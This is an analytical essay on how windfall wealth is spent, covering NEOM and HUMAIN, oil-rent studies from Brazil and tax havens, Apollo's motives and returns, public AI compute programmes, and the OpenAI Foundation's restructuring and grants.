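Saudi Arabia's best-known project is NEOM, a development in the north-west of the country about the size of Belgium. The centrepiece was The Line, two parallel skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. NEOM expected 1.5 million people to live there by 2030. It reduced this figure to 300,000 in 2024, according to Dezeen, and the figure had reportedly fallen to about 100,000 by May 2026, according to Domus' *The Line?* (2026).

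On 22 May, Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* that NEOM had delayed further work on The Line until after 2030. Architects had already begun to plan a smaller, more conventional development that would use what NEOM had built. NEOM also cancelled a contract for a 12.5-kilometre tunnel and scaled back Trojena, a mountain ski resort that will no longer host the Asian Winter Games.

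More than $50 billion had gone into the project by January 2026, according to The Real Deal (2026). Internal estimates of the full cost of The Line rose from about $1.6 trillion in 2021 to as much as $8.8 trillion, almost nine times PIF's total assets. Foreign investors contributed much less than the government had hoped, and PIF recorded an $8 billion write-down.

Heise's *Saudi Arabia significantly scales back Neom* describes NEOM as the kingdom's ultimate prestige project. The description fits The Line well, since an ordinary city could have provided homes and new industries at a fraction of the cost, but work continued for years while the estimates rose. Economists call such projects white elephants and have modelled why leaders choose them. The government eventually cut the project back, when money was short and the delays had become obvious. The people who lived in the area had little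 say. In 2020 security forces killed a villager who had publicly refused to leave his home, and the authorities said he had fired first.

Some of the money is now moving to AI. In April, PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, announced the fund's strategy for 2026 to 2030 and promised "greater focus on AI infrastructure and investments in AI companies", according to Skift's *Saudi Arabia Scraps Tourism Funding In Vision 2030 Shake-Up*. NEOM may become a site for data centres, The New Arab reported, citing the Financial Times.

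Saudi Arabia's main vehicle for AI investment is HUMAIN, a company that builds data centres and develops AI models. The country's sovereign wealth fund, PIF, launched it in May 2025 and plans to keep a majority stake, with the state oil company Aramco taking a large minority stake. According to Fortune (2025), HUMAIN aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would place Saudi Arabia third behind the United States and China. It has agreed with Nvidia and Amazon to install 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and with xAI to build a 500-megawatt data centre.

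The first steps were much smaller than these plans. HUMAIN aimed to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam between April and June 2026, each starting with up to 100 megawatts, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. The first delivery was to include 18,000 Nvidia chips. The kingdom has also used some of its oil windfall to buy a share of the AI windfall, through HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026. That investment became a stake in SpaceX when Musk merged the two companies.

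Data centres are easier to justify commercially than The Line, because HUMAIN can build them in stages and rent out the compute. But the crown prince can direct money to AI as freely as he directed it to The Line, and a target for a share of world computing power can also serve prestige.

### Two studies of missing oil money

Norway, Alaska and Saudi Arabia differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused their choices. Brazilian towns allow a better test because they share the same national laws. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compares coastal municipalities that received royalties from the oil company Petrobras for nearby offshore fields with coastal municipalities that did not. Offshore production has little effect on the rest of the local economy, so differences between the two groups should come mainly from the royalties.

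Royalties made up about 31% of municipal revenue in 2000 in the 20 municipalities with the most oil revenue per person. Municipalities with more oil reported spending more on housing, education, health, transport and payments to residents. But when Caselli and Michaels checked these accounts against household surveys and administrative records, they found that public services, infrastructure and household incomes had improved much less than the reported spending implied, if at all.

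Some of the money may have been stolen. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2009), an earlier version of the study, used news reports and federal police data and found more alleged illegal activity involving mayors where oil output was very large. Allegations are weaker evidence than convictions, and journalists and police may watch rich towns more closely. Waste could also explain part of the gap. One municipality, Presidente Kennedy, ranked first in Brazil for GDP per person, yet only 38% of its residents had access to clean water.

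Brazilian mayors face elections, but elections alone did not ensure that residents got what the accounts recorded. Political institutions do seem to affect a more extreme form of misuse, in which rulers move the money abroad. Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues (2017), in *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, looked for this in confidential data on bank deposits in 17 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from 1977 to 2010.

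A government can change how much oil it produces, but it usually has little control over the world price. Andersen and colleagues therefore treated price changes as unexpected gains or losses. They asked whether deposits from oil-rich countries grew faster than deposits from oil-poor ones when the price rose. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in log deposits = β × (R × change in log oil price) + time effects + other factors

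R is 1 if oil and gas profits averaged more than 5% of a country's GDP and 0 otherwise. The time effects remove worldwide changes such as booms and recessions. Andersen and colleagues estimated β separately for autocracies, which scored −5 or lower on a political regime scale from −10 to 10, and for all other countries.

For autocracies, β was 0.22, which Andersen and colleagues interpret as a 22% rise in haven deposits when the oil price doubles, equal to almost 1.5% of GDP. A doubling also raised the GDP of oil-rich countries by about 10%, so they conclude that roughly 15% of the windfall went into offshore accounts. Calculated exactly from the logarithms, the rise in deposits is about 16%, not 22%. If the GDP figure uses the same approximation, correcting both barely changes the 15% share.

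For the other countries, β was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. That group included weak democracies and mixed regimes as well as countries like Norway. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant when the equation divided countries into oil-rich and oil-poor, but not when it used the size of each country's oil sector.

The data don't show who owned the accounts. Andersen and colleagues infer that political elites did, partly because deposits from autocracies also rose in the months before elections, when rulers risked losing power. Private savers might also have worried about a change of power, but the effect was stronger in autocracies with large oil sectors. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out shares and bonds, as well as deposits held through shell companies in other havens. It is an average across many autocracies, so it doesn't show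 what happened in Saudi Arabia or any other single country.

### Where oil is a poor guide to AI

The biggest difference between oil and AI windfalls is who receives the money first. Andersen and colleagues note that national oil companies control around 75% of world oil production, and that governments typically receive about half of any extra income from the rest. AI windfalls go first to companies and their shareholders. When Andersen and colleagues repeated their test for goods that governments usually don't control, such as wool, rubber and rice, they found no rise in deposits in tax havens. Their oil result therefore doesn't apply directly to AI founders' fortunes. It is more relevant to a state-owned company such as HUMAIN, or to the feared "intelligence curse", in which governments that live on AI revenue need their citizens less.

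Norway can tax oil companies at 78% partly because they have to go where the oil is. AI companies can move some of their profits, staff and future data centres to another country. This would make it harder to finance a national fund from AI, such as the proposed US wealth fund, unless the government owned shares in the companies or several countries taxed them together.

Norway sells oil for cash and invests the money in thousands of companies. AI founders and foundations often hold most of their wealth in one company, and selling a large stake quickly can lower the share price. The amount available under a 3% spending rule would also be erratic. Three per cent of Anthropic's value was about $45 billion on investors' lower estimates in late October 2026 and about $60 billion at the first trade on 19 November.

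Compute is harder to save than oil. A country can leave oil in the ground and sell it decades later, but nobody can store an hour of computing time, and chips become outdated within years. A company with spare compute has to use it, rent it out or give it away at once, so it can't build up a reserve of compute for later safety research the way Norway saves oil revenue for later generations.

Even where AI wealth can be saved, the reasons for saving it differ from those for oil. Norway saves because its oil will run out and future Norwegians will still need pensions and hospitals. AI revenue may keep growing, while the harms that safety research is meant to prevent could arrive within a few years. In that case, a fund that spends only 3% a year would hold back most of its money when the research could do the most good.

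## State programmes: Apollo and government AI computers

Governments also choose technical goals and pay for them directly. The best-documented example is Apollo, the US programme that landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Congress funded Apollo from the ordinary federal budget, not from a windfall. President Kennedy and his advisers left memos and tapes that show why they chose the Moon, and economists have since estimated how the spending affected the economy. Several governments are now paying for AI computers and must decide who can use them.

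### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

On 12 April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landing on the Moon or a crewed trip there and back. He also asked whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". His remaining questions were about cost, working hours, rocket fuel and effort, and none were about what scientists might learn.

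In *Evaluation of Space Program*, his reply to Kennedy on 28 April, Johnson (1961) wrote that a Moon landing was the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union, and that it was possible by 1966 or 1967. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May, when American astronauts had spent a total of 15 minutes in space. He had therefore decided that he wanted a spectacular contest the United States could win before he chose the Moon.

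Kennedy spoke even more plainly in a White House meeting taped on 21 November 1962. He had called in NASA's administrator, James Webb, and Brainerd Holmes, who ran its crewed flights. Holmes wanted more than $400 million extra for Apollo, but Webb had turned him down and refused to let him take the money from other programmes, including space science. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, Kennedy told Webb that the Soviet Union had made the Moon race "a test of the system", and that otherwise the country shouldn't be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space".

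Webb wanted the United States to lead in every important area of space, and he repeated this in a letter written with his deputies, Dryden and Seamans. He also had a practical reason to fund other work, because Kennedy might have delayed the Moon landing by moving all the money to the crewed flights. Centaur, a rocket stage for robotic probes, was not part of Apollo, but it gave NASA its first experience with liquid hydrogen, which later fuelled two of the three stages of the Moon rocket. Engineers also needed probes to study the lunar surface before they could design a lander.

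When Kennedy and Webb had this argument, the Soviet Union had not yet committed to landing a man on the Moon, and the Americans had no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme. Kennedy proposed that the two countries go to the Moon together in June 1961 and again in September 1963, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed little interest. Kennedy may have made these offers because he mainly wanted to explore space, or because he was looking for a cheaper way to handle the rivalry. NASA favours the second explanation and describes him as quietly looking for ways out of his commitment. In another recording, made in 1963 and released by the JFK Library (2011), he worried that the programme would "look like a stunt" without a military use.

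This is strong evidence of Kennedy's motives, because he was speaking privately and contradicting his public image. It is weaker evidence about the motives of the members of Congress who voted for the money, many of whom wanted contracts for their own states. National standing could also have had practical value in the Cold War. Webb told Kennedy that John Glenn's orbital flight might have helped him in the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Webb offered no evidence, and the claim would be very hard to test.

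### What Apollo cost and what Congress cut

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The Saturn rockets cost $9.4 billion and the spacecraft $8.1 billion. Adding the robotic Moon probes and Gemini, the crewed programme in which astronauts practised for Apollo, brings the total to $28 billion, or 57% of everything NASA spent in those years.

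NASA's share of the federal budget rose from about 0.9% in 1961 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966, according to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). The peak share of today's federal budget, which is about $7 trillion, would be roughly $300 billion a year. In 1965 about 411,000 people worked on NASA's programmes, nine in ten of them for private contractors and fewer than one in fifty at universities.

Spending on Apollo peaked three years before the first landing. Some of the later decline was normal, since engineers had finished most of the design work by then, but Congress also cut NASA's overall budget. The agency's share of the federal budget fell to 1.9% in 1970 and stayed between 0.75% and 1% from 1975 to the end of the century. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings. In its 1973 budget proposal, it stated that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no further money. The giant Saturn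 V rocket flew for the last time in 1973, when it launched the Skylab space station.

It is harder to establish what the country gave up for Apollo, because Congress could have spent the money on anything or left it with taxpayers. Within NASA, Apollo's closest competitor for money was space science, whose budget Webb protected from Holmes in 1962. The civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a protest at the launch site on the eve of Apollo 11, objecting that the government was paying for a Moon trip while Americans went hungry. But Congress might not have given the money to the poor if it had cancelled Apollo, so the full $309 billion does not measure what the poor lost.

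More money probably would not have led to an earlier landing either. In 1963 Holmes's successor, George Mueller, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not take place until 1971. He saved time by testing all the parts of the rocket together instead of one by one. He also cut the number of uncrewed Saturn V test flights from six to three, and NASA flew only two of them. The lander then became the slowest part of the programme. NASA attributes the lander's late arrival, in the summer of 1969, to basic technical problems that extra staff and funding could not have solved.

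### Did the space race pay for itself?

Supporters of large state projects often argue that the technology spreads to other industries and eventually repays the cost. Economists call these wider benefits spillovers. If they are right, a leader's desire for prestige matters little, because the public gets its money back anyway.

This is difficult to test for the space race because NASA gave contracts to firms that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown without NASA. To measure what a space programme requires without relying on NASA's choices, Kantor and Whalley used the CIA's declassified reports on Soviet space technology. The Soviets had little contact with American firms, so their choice of technology did not reflect which American industries were about to grow.

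Kantor and Whalley compared the technical terms in these reports with US patents from before 1958 and gave each industry in each county a score for similarity. An industry with an above-median score counted as highly capable in space technology before the race began. They then followed 19 manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. In simplified form, the equation in their 2023 draft is:

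outcome = β₁ × (C × S × R) + β₂ × (C × S × P) + place, industry and year effects + other factors

C is 1 if an industry in a county was highly capable and 0 otherwise. S is 1 for the two space industries, electronics and transport equipment. R is 1 during the space race (1959–1972), and P is 1 in the two decades after it. β₁ measures the extra growth of capable space industries during the race, and β₂ measures it for the years after.

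For example, the method compares electronics firms in a highly capable county with those in a less capable one, then subtracts the same difference for an industry unrelated to space, such as food processing. If the first county's whole economy was booming, both of its industries should have grown faster, and the subtraction removes that effect.

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, the published version of the study, found that NASA contracts increased output, employment and investment in the space industries but had only modest economic effects overall. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview with both economists, Kantor put the space industries' growth at 35% to 50% compared with other industries and counties. He and Whalley found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The favoured firms became larger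 but not clearly more productive, even by the early 1990s, twenty years after the last Moon landing.

They also estimated a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, meaning that each dollar the government spent on contracts added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The rest of the return would have to come from the landing itself or from benefits the study could not detect.

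The 2023 draft had put the multiplier at 1.6, more than five times the published 0.3. The published figure replaces the draft's, but such a large revision is a reason not to treat it as exact. Neither version found that space race spending did more for the economy than other spending. Even the draft's 1.6 was below the 1.8 to 2.0 that it cited for other government spending.

The study could still have missed some benefits. The draft describes its estimates as a lower bound for technological spillovers because they leave out universities, NASA's own laboratories, other countries and all industries except manufacturing. Comparisons between places also miss gains that occur everywhere at once. The space programme helped to develop integrated circuits, the chips inside every later computer. If cheaper chips made firms more productive in every county, the year effects would absorb the gain and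 the study would not attribute it to the space race.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for gains of this kind across the whole US economy. They identified 257 large increases and cuts in the research budgets of five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019. They excluded 46 that Congress had made in response to short-term economic conditions, such as a recession, and tracked business productivity for 15 years after the others.

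A budget increase that raised the government's stock of civilian research by 1% was followed by productivity about 0.2% higher after 15 years. Defence research showed no clear long-run gain. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated an annual return of 140% to 210% on civilian research, after excluding gains from roads, schools and other public works.

This figure comes from a rough calculation. The stock of civilian government research averaged 3.9% of GDP, so increasing it by 1% costs 0.039% of GDP. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that this increase directly raises output by about 0.06%. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so each extra dollar of research adds roughly $1.50 to output every year while the research stays useful.

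This estimate applies to civilian research as a whole, but Fieldhouse and Mertens also ran their test with NASA's budget alone. Productivity again rose by about 0.2%, but more slowly. That is the best evidence against Kantor and Whalley's conclusion, and the longer delay might help explain why other researchers have trouble finding the gain.

This is still weak evidence that Apollo repaid its cost. There was only one space race, so a national comparison can't be checked against a second case. Businesses were also investing heavily in research in the 1960s, and governments were building roads and power systems quickly. Fieldhouse and Mertens control for many such changes, but they could not observe the decade without them. NASA's budget also paid for satellites, aircraft research and space science, which could have produced the gains.

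Some of the benefit may have gone abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that the world gains about twice as much from US civilian research as the United States does. If that holds for space research, studies of US counties miss about half of the gain.

A government that wants research spillovers can pay for research directly, so even a large return on research would not justify choosing the Moon as the goal. When Congress raises civilian research budgets, up to 32 cents of each extra dollar goes to basic research, whose benefits tend to spread most widely. Kantor argues that the race to the Moon mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. Whalley concludes that people should judge such a mission by how much they value completing it. By that test, Apollo was worth its cost only if the landing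 and the prestige it brought were worth most of the money.

### Who can use government AI computers

Apollo had a single goal, and everyone could see when NASA had reached it. An AI computer can support almost any project, so what the public gets from it depends largely on who allocates its computing time. The table shows five programmes as governments announced them between 2023 and 2025.

| Programme | Size | Who allocates the time | Intended use |
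|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 Nvidia chips | The government and its research funding agency | Research, with priority for the AI Security Institute |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, US | Time on federal machines and donated company services | The National Science Foundation and partner agencies | Academic research and teaching |
| Genesis Mission, US | National laboratories' supercomputers, with 110,000 more Nvidia chips planned at one laboratory | The Department of Energy | Science, energy and national security |
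| CalCompute, California | To be proposed by a consortium | To be proposed by a consortium | Safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI |
| AI gigafactories, EU | About 100,000 chips each, at up to five sites | Public-private operators | Industry and research |

Safety research has the clearest claim on computer time in the UK. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025. The government had promised priority access to its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Priority puts the institute ahead of other users when it needs the machine, but does not guarantee it a fixed share of the hours. A minister can also change this priority much more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

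The National AI Research Resource is meant to give university researchers some of the compute that companies have. An official task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 that relied partly on donations, including $30 million of support from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. The pilot's first call for projects prioritised safe and trustworthy AI, health care and the environment. However, AI companies may donate less when their customers want more chips, which would shrink the resource.

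President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, putting the Department of Energy in charge of combining the national laboratories' computers and data into one system for AI-assisted science. The order lists six priority fields, which don't include AI safety: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. The mission resembles Apollo in one respect, because the order presents it as part of a race for technological dominance and compares it with the Manhattan Project. But any better batteries or medicines it produced would be useful whichever country won.

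Of the government programmes, California's CalCompute has the stated purpose closest to safety. A 2025 state law, SB 53, set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and report by January 2027. The plan depends on funding that legislators would have to approve separately. The EU's gigafactories, by contrast, are meant mainly to let European companies train large models without depending on American suppliers. The European Commission proposed them in February 2025 with €20 billion of planned investment.

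Government AI computers are small compared with those that companies use. One of the largest open to researchers is Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which has 63,744 Intel graphics chips and draws about 39 megawatts. Anthropic leases roughly 325,000 chips from SpaceX, five times as many as Aurora has, and the data centre that HUMAIN and xAI plan in Saudi Arabia would draw about 13 times as much power as Aurora. Scientists from any country can apply for time on Aurora, and expert reviewers choose the projects.

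The difference is greater for Isambard-AI. Running continuously, its 5,448 chips provide about 48 million chip-hours a year, which Anthropic's leased chips provide in about six days. These comparisons are approximate because a newer chip does more work in an hour than an older one, and Intel designed Aurora's chips for scientific simulations as well as AI.

Some safety research, such as studying how a small, openly available model works internally, may need only a few chips, and Isambard-AI could run hundreds of such projects at once. Larger machines matter more for training a large model from scratch under different safety methods, or for testing behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. Company safety teams can do that work if their employers give them the compute. The 100,000-chip machines planned in the United States and Europe would narrow the gap for outside researchers,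 though each would have less than a third of the chips in Anthropic's lease with SpaceX.

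## The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and similar assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. This made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a New York Times report on a new tax filing. Apart from taxes, the public has a claim on OpenAI's gains only through the foundation, and OpenAI has changed the terms of that claim twice.

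### From research charity to shareholder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, so all the gains from its research would have had to serve that mission. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donations totaled about $130 million, far too little for the compute that large models need.

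In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a company that it controlled and that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped returns for the first investors at 100 times their stake and expected to offer later investors lower multiples. Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was in effect an attempt to define the windfall in advance. The company never earned enough to reach the caps, so the nonprofit received nothing this way.

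The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP, 2026).

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer control the company. A group of former employees, law professors and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), published that September, OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion.

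OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, and investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their value. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026), worth about $130 billion at the time (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which takes effect if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

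### When the cap would have paid more

The old arrangement gave the nonprofit nothing until investors had received their full capped return, and then everything. The new one gives it about a quarter of the company whatever happens. In simplified form, with V as the total value that OpenAI creates for its owners and C as the most that investors and staff could receive under the caps:

nonprofit's part under the caps = V − C, or 0 if V is less than C

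nonprofit's part under the new stake = 0.26 × V

The two are equal when V is C divided by 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. Above that point, the caps would have given the nonprofit more. The table assumes that C is $1 trillion, based on $20 billion of investment at an average cap of 50 times. The true value of C is not public, and the table leaves out the warrant.

| Value created, $ billion | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
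|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 260 |
| 1,350 | 350 | 351 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,600 |

When OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, in October 2025, the Foundation was clearly better off with the shares. The caps were designed for the case where OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, and they would have mattered only then. The warrant makes up for some of the loss in that case, but OpenAI did not announce how many shares it covers. To match the caps in the last row, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 90%.

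Even a small chance of that outcome makes a large difference to the comparison. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI ends up worth $500 billion and a 10% chance that it ends up worth $10 trillion. The 26% stake would then give the nonprofit $377 billion on average. The capped arrangement would give it $900 billion on average, but with a 90% chance of giving it nothing.

The example assumes that the company's value is fixed, but OpenAI argued that the change would raise it. Investors supply less money if their returns are capped, and SoftBank had made part of its 2025 investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of that year. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion with the caps and $2 trillion with ordinary shares, the Foundation would gain $520 billion from the change.

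The caps may also have been weaker than they looked. Press reports in 2023 described an agreement to raise them by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of $1 trillion would pass $6 trillion within ten years, and the nonprofit would then get nothing from a company worth $5 trillion. But the Foundation's new stake can be diluted whenever OpenAI issues shares to others. If new investors received 10% of the company this way, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 23.4%.

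### Promises and payments

Under the profit caps, the nonprofit could only wait for money. It now owns shares that it can sell or borrow against, so it can largely decide the size and timing of its grants.

| Date | Promised or approved | Granted or paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | $7.6 million |
| July 2025 | $50 million for community groups | |
| October 2025 | $25 billion for health and AI resilience, with no date | |
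| 2025, whole year | | About $41 million |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | |
| April to early December 2026 | $1 billion approved | Several hundred million dollars |

The largest promise, $25 billion, is also the vaguest. In December 2025, Newsday noted that the Foundation had not indicated how quickly it would pay out the money. In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's AI resilience programme, still gave the timing only as "in the years ahead" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. At $1 billion a year, the full payout would take 25 years.

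The March promise was more specific. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year, a forecast that nobody could legally enforce. 凤凰网 reported that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months. If approvals count, it reached the figure more than three months early, but it had not yet paid out that much.

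The Foundation gives very little relative to its assets. The $41 million it gave in 2025 was about 0.025% of the $167 billion it held at the end of the year, partly because it had received its shares only in late October. The $1 billion it approved in 2026 is 0.6% of those assets. The Gates Foundation, with roughly half the assets, planned to spend $9 billion in 2026.

The 5% payout rule covers only private foundations. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, and the word "foundation" in its new name doesn't change its tax status. If the rule applied, the nonprofit would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year on its assets of $167 billion, enough to fulfil the $25 billion promise in three years.

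The Foundation could lose its status as a public charity. Under the test it relies on, an organisation normally has to get at least a third of its support from the general public or the government, though a tenth can be enough in some circumstances. OpenAI's nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024. Dividends count towards total support but not public support, while gains from selling shares are excluded from both, so how the Foundation turns its stake into cash could affect the result. If it became a private foundation, it would face the payout rule and a limit on business ownership, generally 20% of a company's voting shares. The ownership limit alone gives it a strong reason to remain a public charity.

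### What the grants pay for

In December 2025 the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups, which left about half a million dollars of that year's money for everything else. Its programmes became much broader in 2026, and the table adds up the main amounts it announced between April and October.

| Programme | Announced in 2026, $ million | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 250 | 38% |
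| Life sciences | More than 225 | 34% |
| AI resilience | More than 130 | 20% |
| Community groups | 59.5 | 9% |

The total is about $665 million, or two-thirds of the $1 billion that the Foundation had approved by December. These figures are announced amounts rather than payments. The $250 million for jobs covers the Foundation's own projects and partnerships as well as grants, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, a Russian article based on a Reuters report. The money is for studying how AI affects work, helping people who are already losing jobs and finding ways to share the economic gains more fairly. When the Foundation announced the programme in May, it had not yet named any specific projects.

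The record of what the money buys is clearest in life sciences. In April, Jacob Trefethen, who heads that programme, announced in *AI for Alzheimer's* a total of more than $100 million for six research institutions to generate data, design drugs and look for new treatments. He had previously overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

In September the Foundation added more than $125 million for scientific data that any researcher can use. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue in *Public Data for Health* that some valuable data sets are never created because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. Economists make the same argument for funding public goods in general. One grant goes to OpenADMET, which measures how small molecules move through the body and runs open competitions to predict it. About 90% of candidate drugs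 fail in clinical trials, often because researchers could not predict this movement. Another grant will fund an attempt to acquire the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, including correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration, and publish them so that other companies can avoid the same mistakes.

The University of North Carolina received $40 million of this money, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). Its researchers want to improve cancer vaccines made for individual patients. To design one, doctors sequence the tumour and predict which abnormal proteins appear on the surface of its cells. The researchers will measure those proteins directly in hundreds of tumours, check how strongly each patient's immune system reacts to them, and publish the anonymised data. OpenAI can train models on such data, but so can its competitors,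 which makes the data a public good.

The grants to community groups are smaller and more numerous. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied in the first round. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows that the Foundation completed its initial $50 million with $9.5 million for health and local journalism. In October 2026 it gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The recipients include legal aid offices, a jazz workshop and local newsrooms. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the fund as "product-agnostic", meaning recipients may use any company's AI tools or none.

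That rule counters the suspicion that the grants are a way to find customers for ChatGPT, but they could still earn OpenAI goodwill. OpenAI promised the first $50 million in July 2025, while it was negotiating with the two attorneys general, and the goodwill of 208 organisations is useful to a company in that position. However, an advisory commission had recommended more support for communities, and the Foundation renewed the fund after the negotiations ended, so political advantage is at most part of the explanation.

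### How much is safety research?

The nonprofit granted only $7.6 million in 2024, at least a quarter of it for AI safety. Observer lists $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for the University of California, Berkeley, to study superalignment, which means keeping AI systems under human control even when they are more capable than people. In 2023, the company had separately promised 20% of its compute to this research. The safety fund pays for research and independent tests of advanced models, and its backers include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

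The Foundation now puts safety under "AI resilience", a much wider programme. In March 2026 it covered model safety, biosecurity and the effects of AI on children and teenagers. By June the Foundation had added cybersecurity and was finalising more than $130 million in grants across the four areas.

Model safety is the only area that is clearly research on the safety of AI systems. Zaremba defines it as work on whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. He wants to fund independent evaluators, public systems for checking models in use, and alignment science. The biosecurity work includes protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and early detection of outbreaks. The cybersecurity work is meant to protect important organisations that cannot afford strong defences. The research on young people is about how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

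The Foundation did not publish the recipients or the split between these areas when it announced the grants. In October 2026, the June post was still the latest news about the programme on the Foundation's home page. If each area received an equal share, model safety would get about $33 million, or 3% of the $1 billion approved by December and 0.02% of the Foundation's assets. This is an illustration, not an estimate, and the true figure could be several times higher or close to zero.

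Zaremba justifies the wider category by saying that alignment is only one part of the task, although OpenAI's early staff believed that a good outcome depended mainly on solving it. AI companies already spend heavily on model safety, but few of them have a reason to pay for air filters or a hospital's cyber defences. Such measures also work when safety research fails. For example, an air filter removes a dangerous virus whether the virus was designed with an AI model, made without one or caught from an animal.

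However, companies can keep their safety research secret and can cut its budget when money is short. Outside researchers depend on funders such as the Foundation. Better filters would do little against a model that deceives its developers. Biosecurity and child safety have other possible funders, including health ministries and education departments. Spending on the wider category can therefore be sensible and still leave little for independent safety research.

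If the Foundation funds outside evaluators, many will face a conflict of interest because they will be testing OpenAI's models while relying on money from OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder. Publishing their contracts and giving them multi-year grants would reduce the pressure on them.

### Slow payment and dependence on one company

Critics can point out that the Foundation owns more than any other charity in the country but gave away only $41 million in a year. The Foundation's defence is that its work is "just beginning", as Taylor put it in March 2026. At the time, it was still looking for an executive director and had only recently hired its programme heads. A new funder that tried to spend $8 billion in its first year could easily waste much of it. Payments also rose at least fivefold between 2025 and 2026. But the $25 billion has no timetable, and the Foundation's defence weakens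 with each year it goes without one.

Brian Mittendorf, who teaches nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, warned in the WTOP article against judging the nonprofit by its tax forms alone. He considers it equally important whether OpenAI's products serve humanity. If so, the Foundation's control of the company could do more good or harm than its grants. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, claimed in a lawsuit that its leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's mission for profit.

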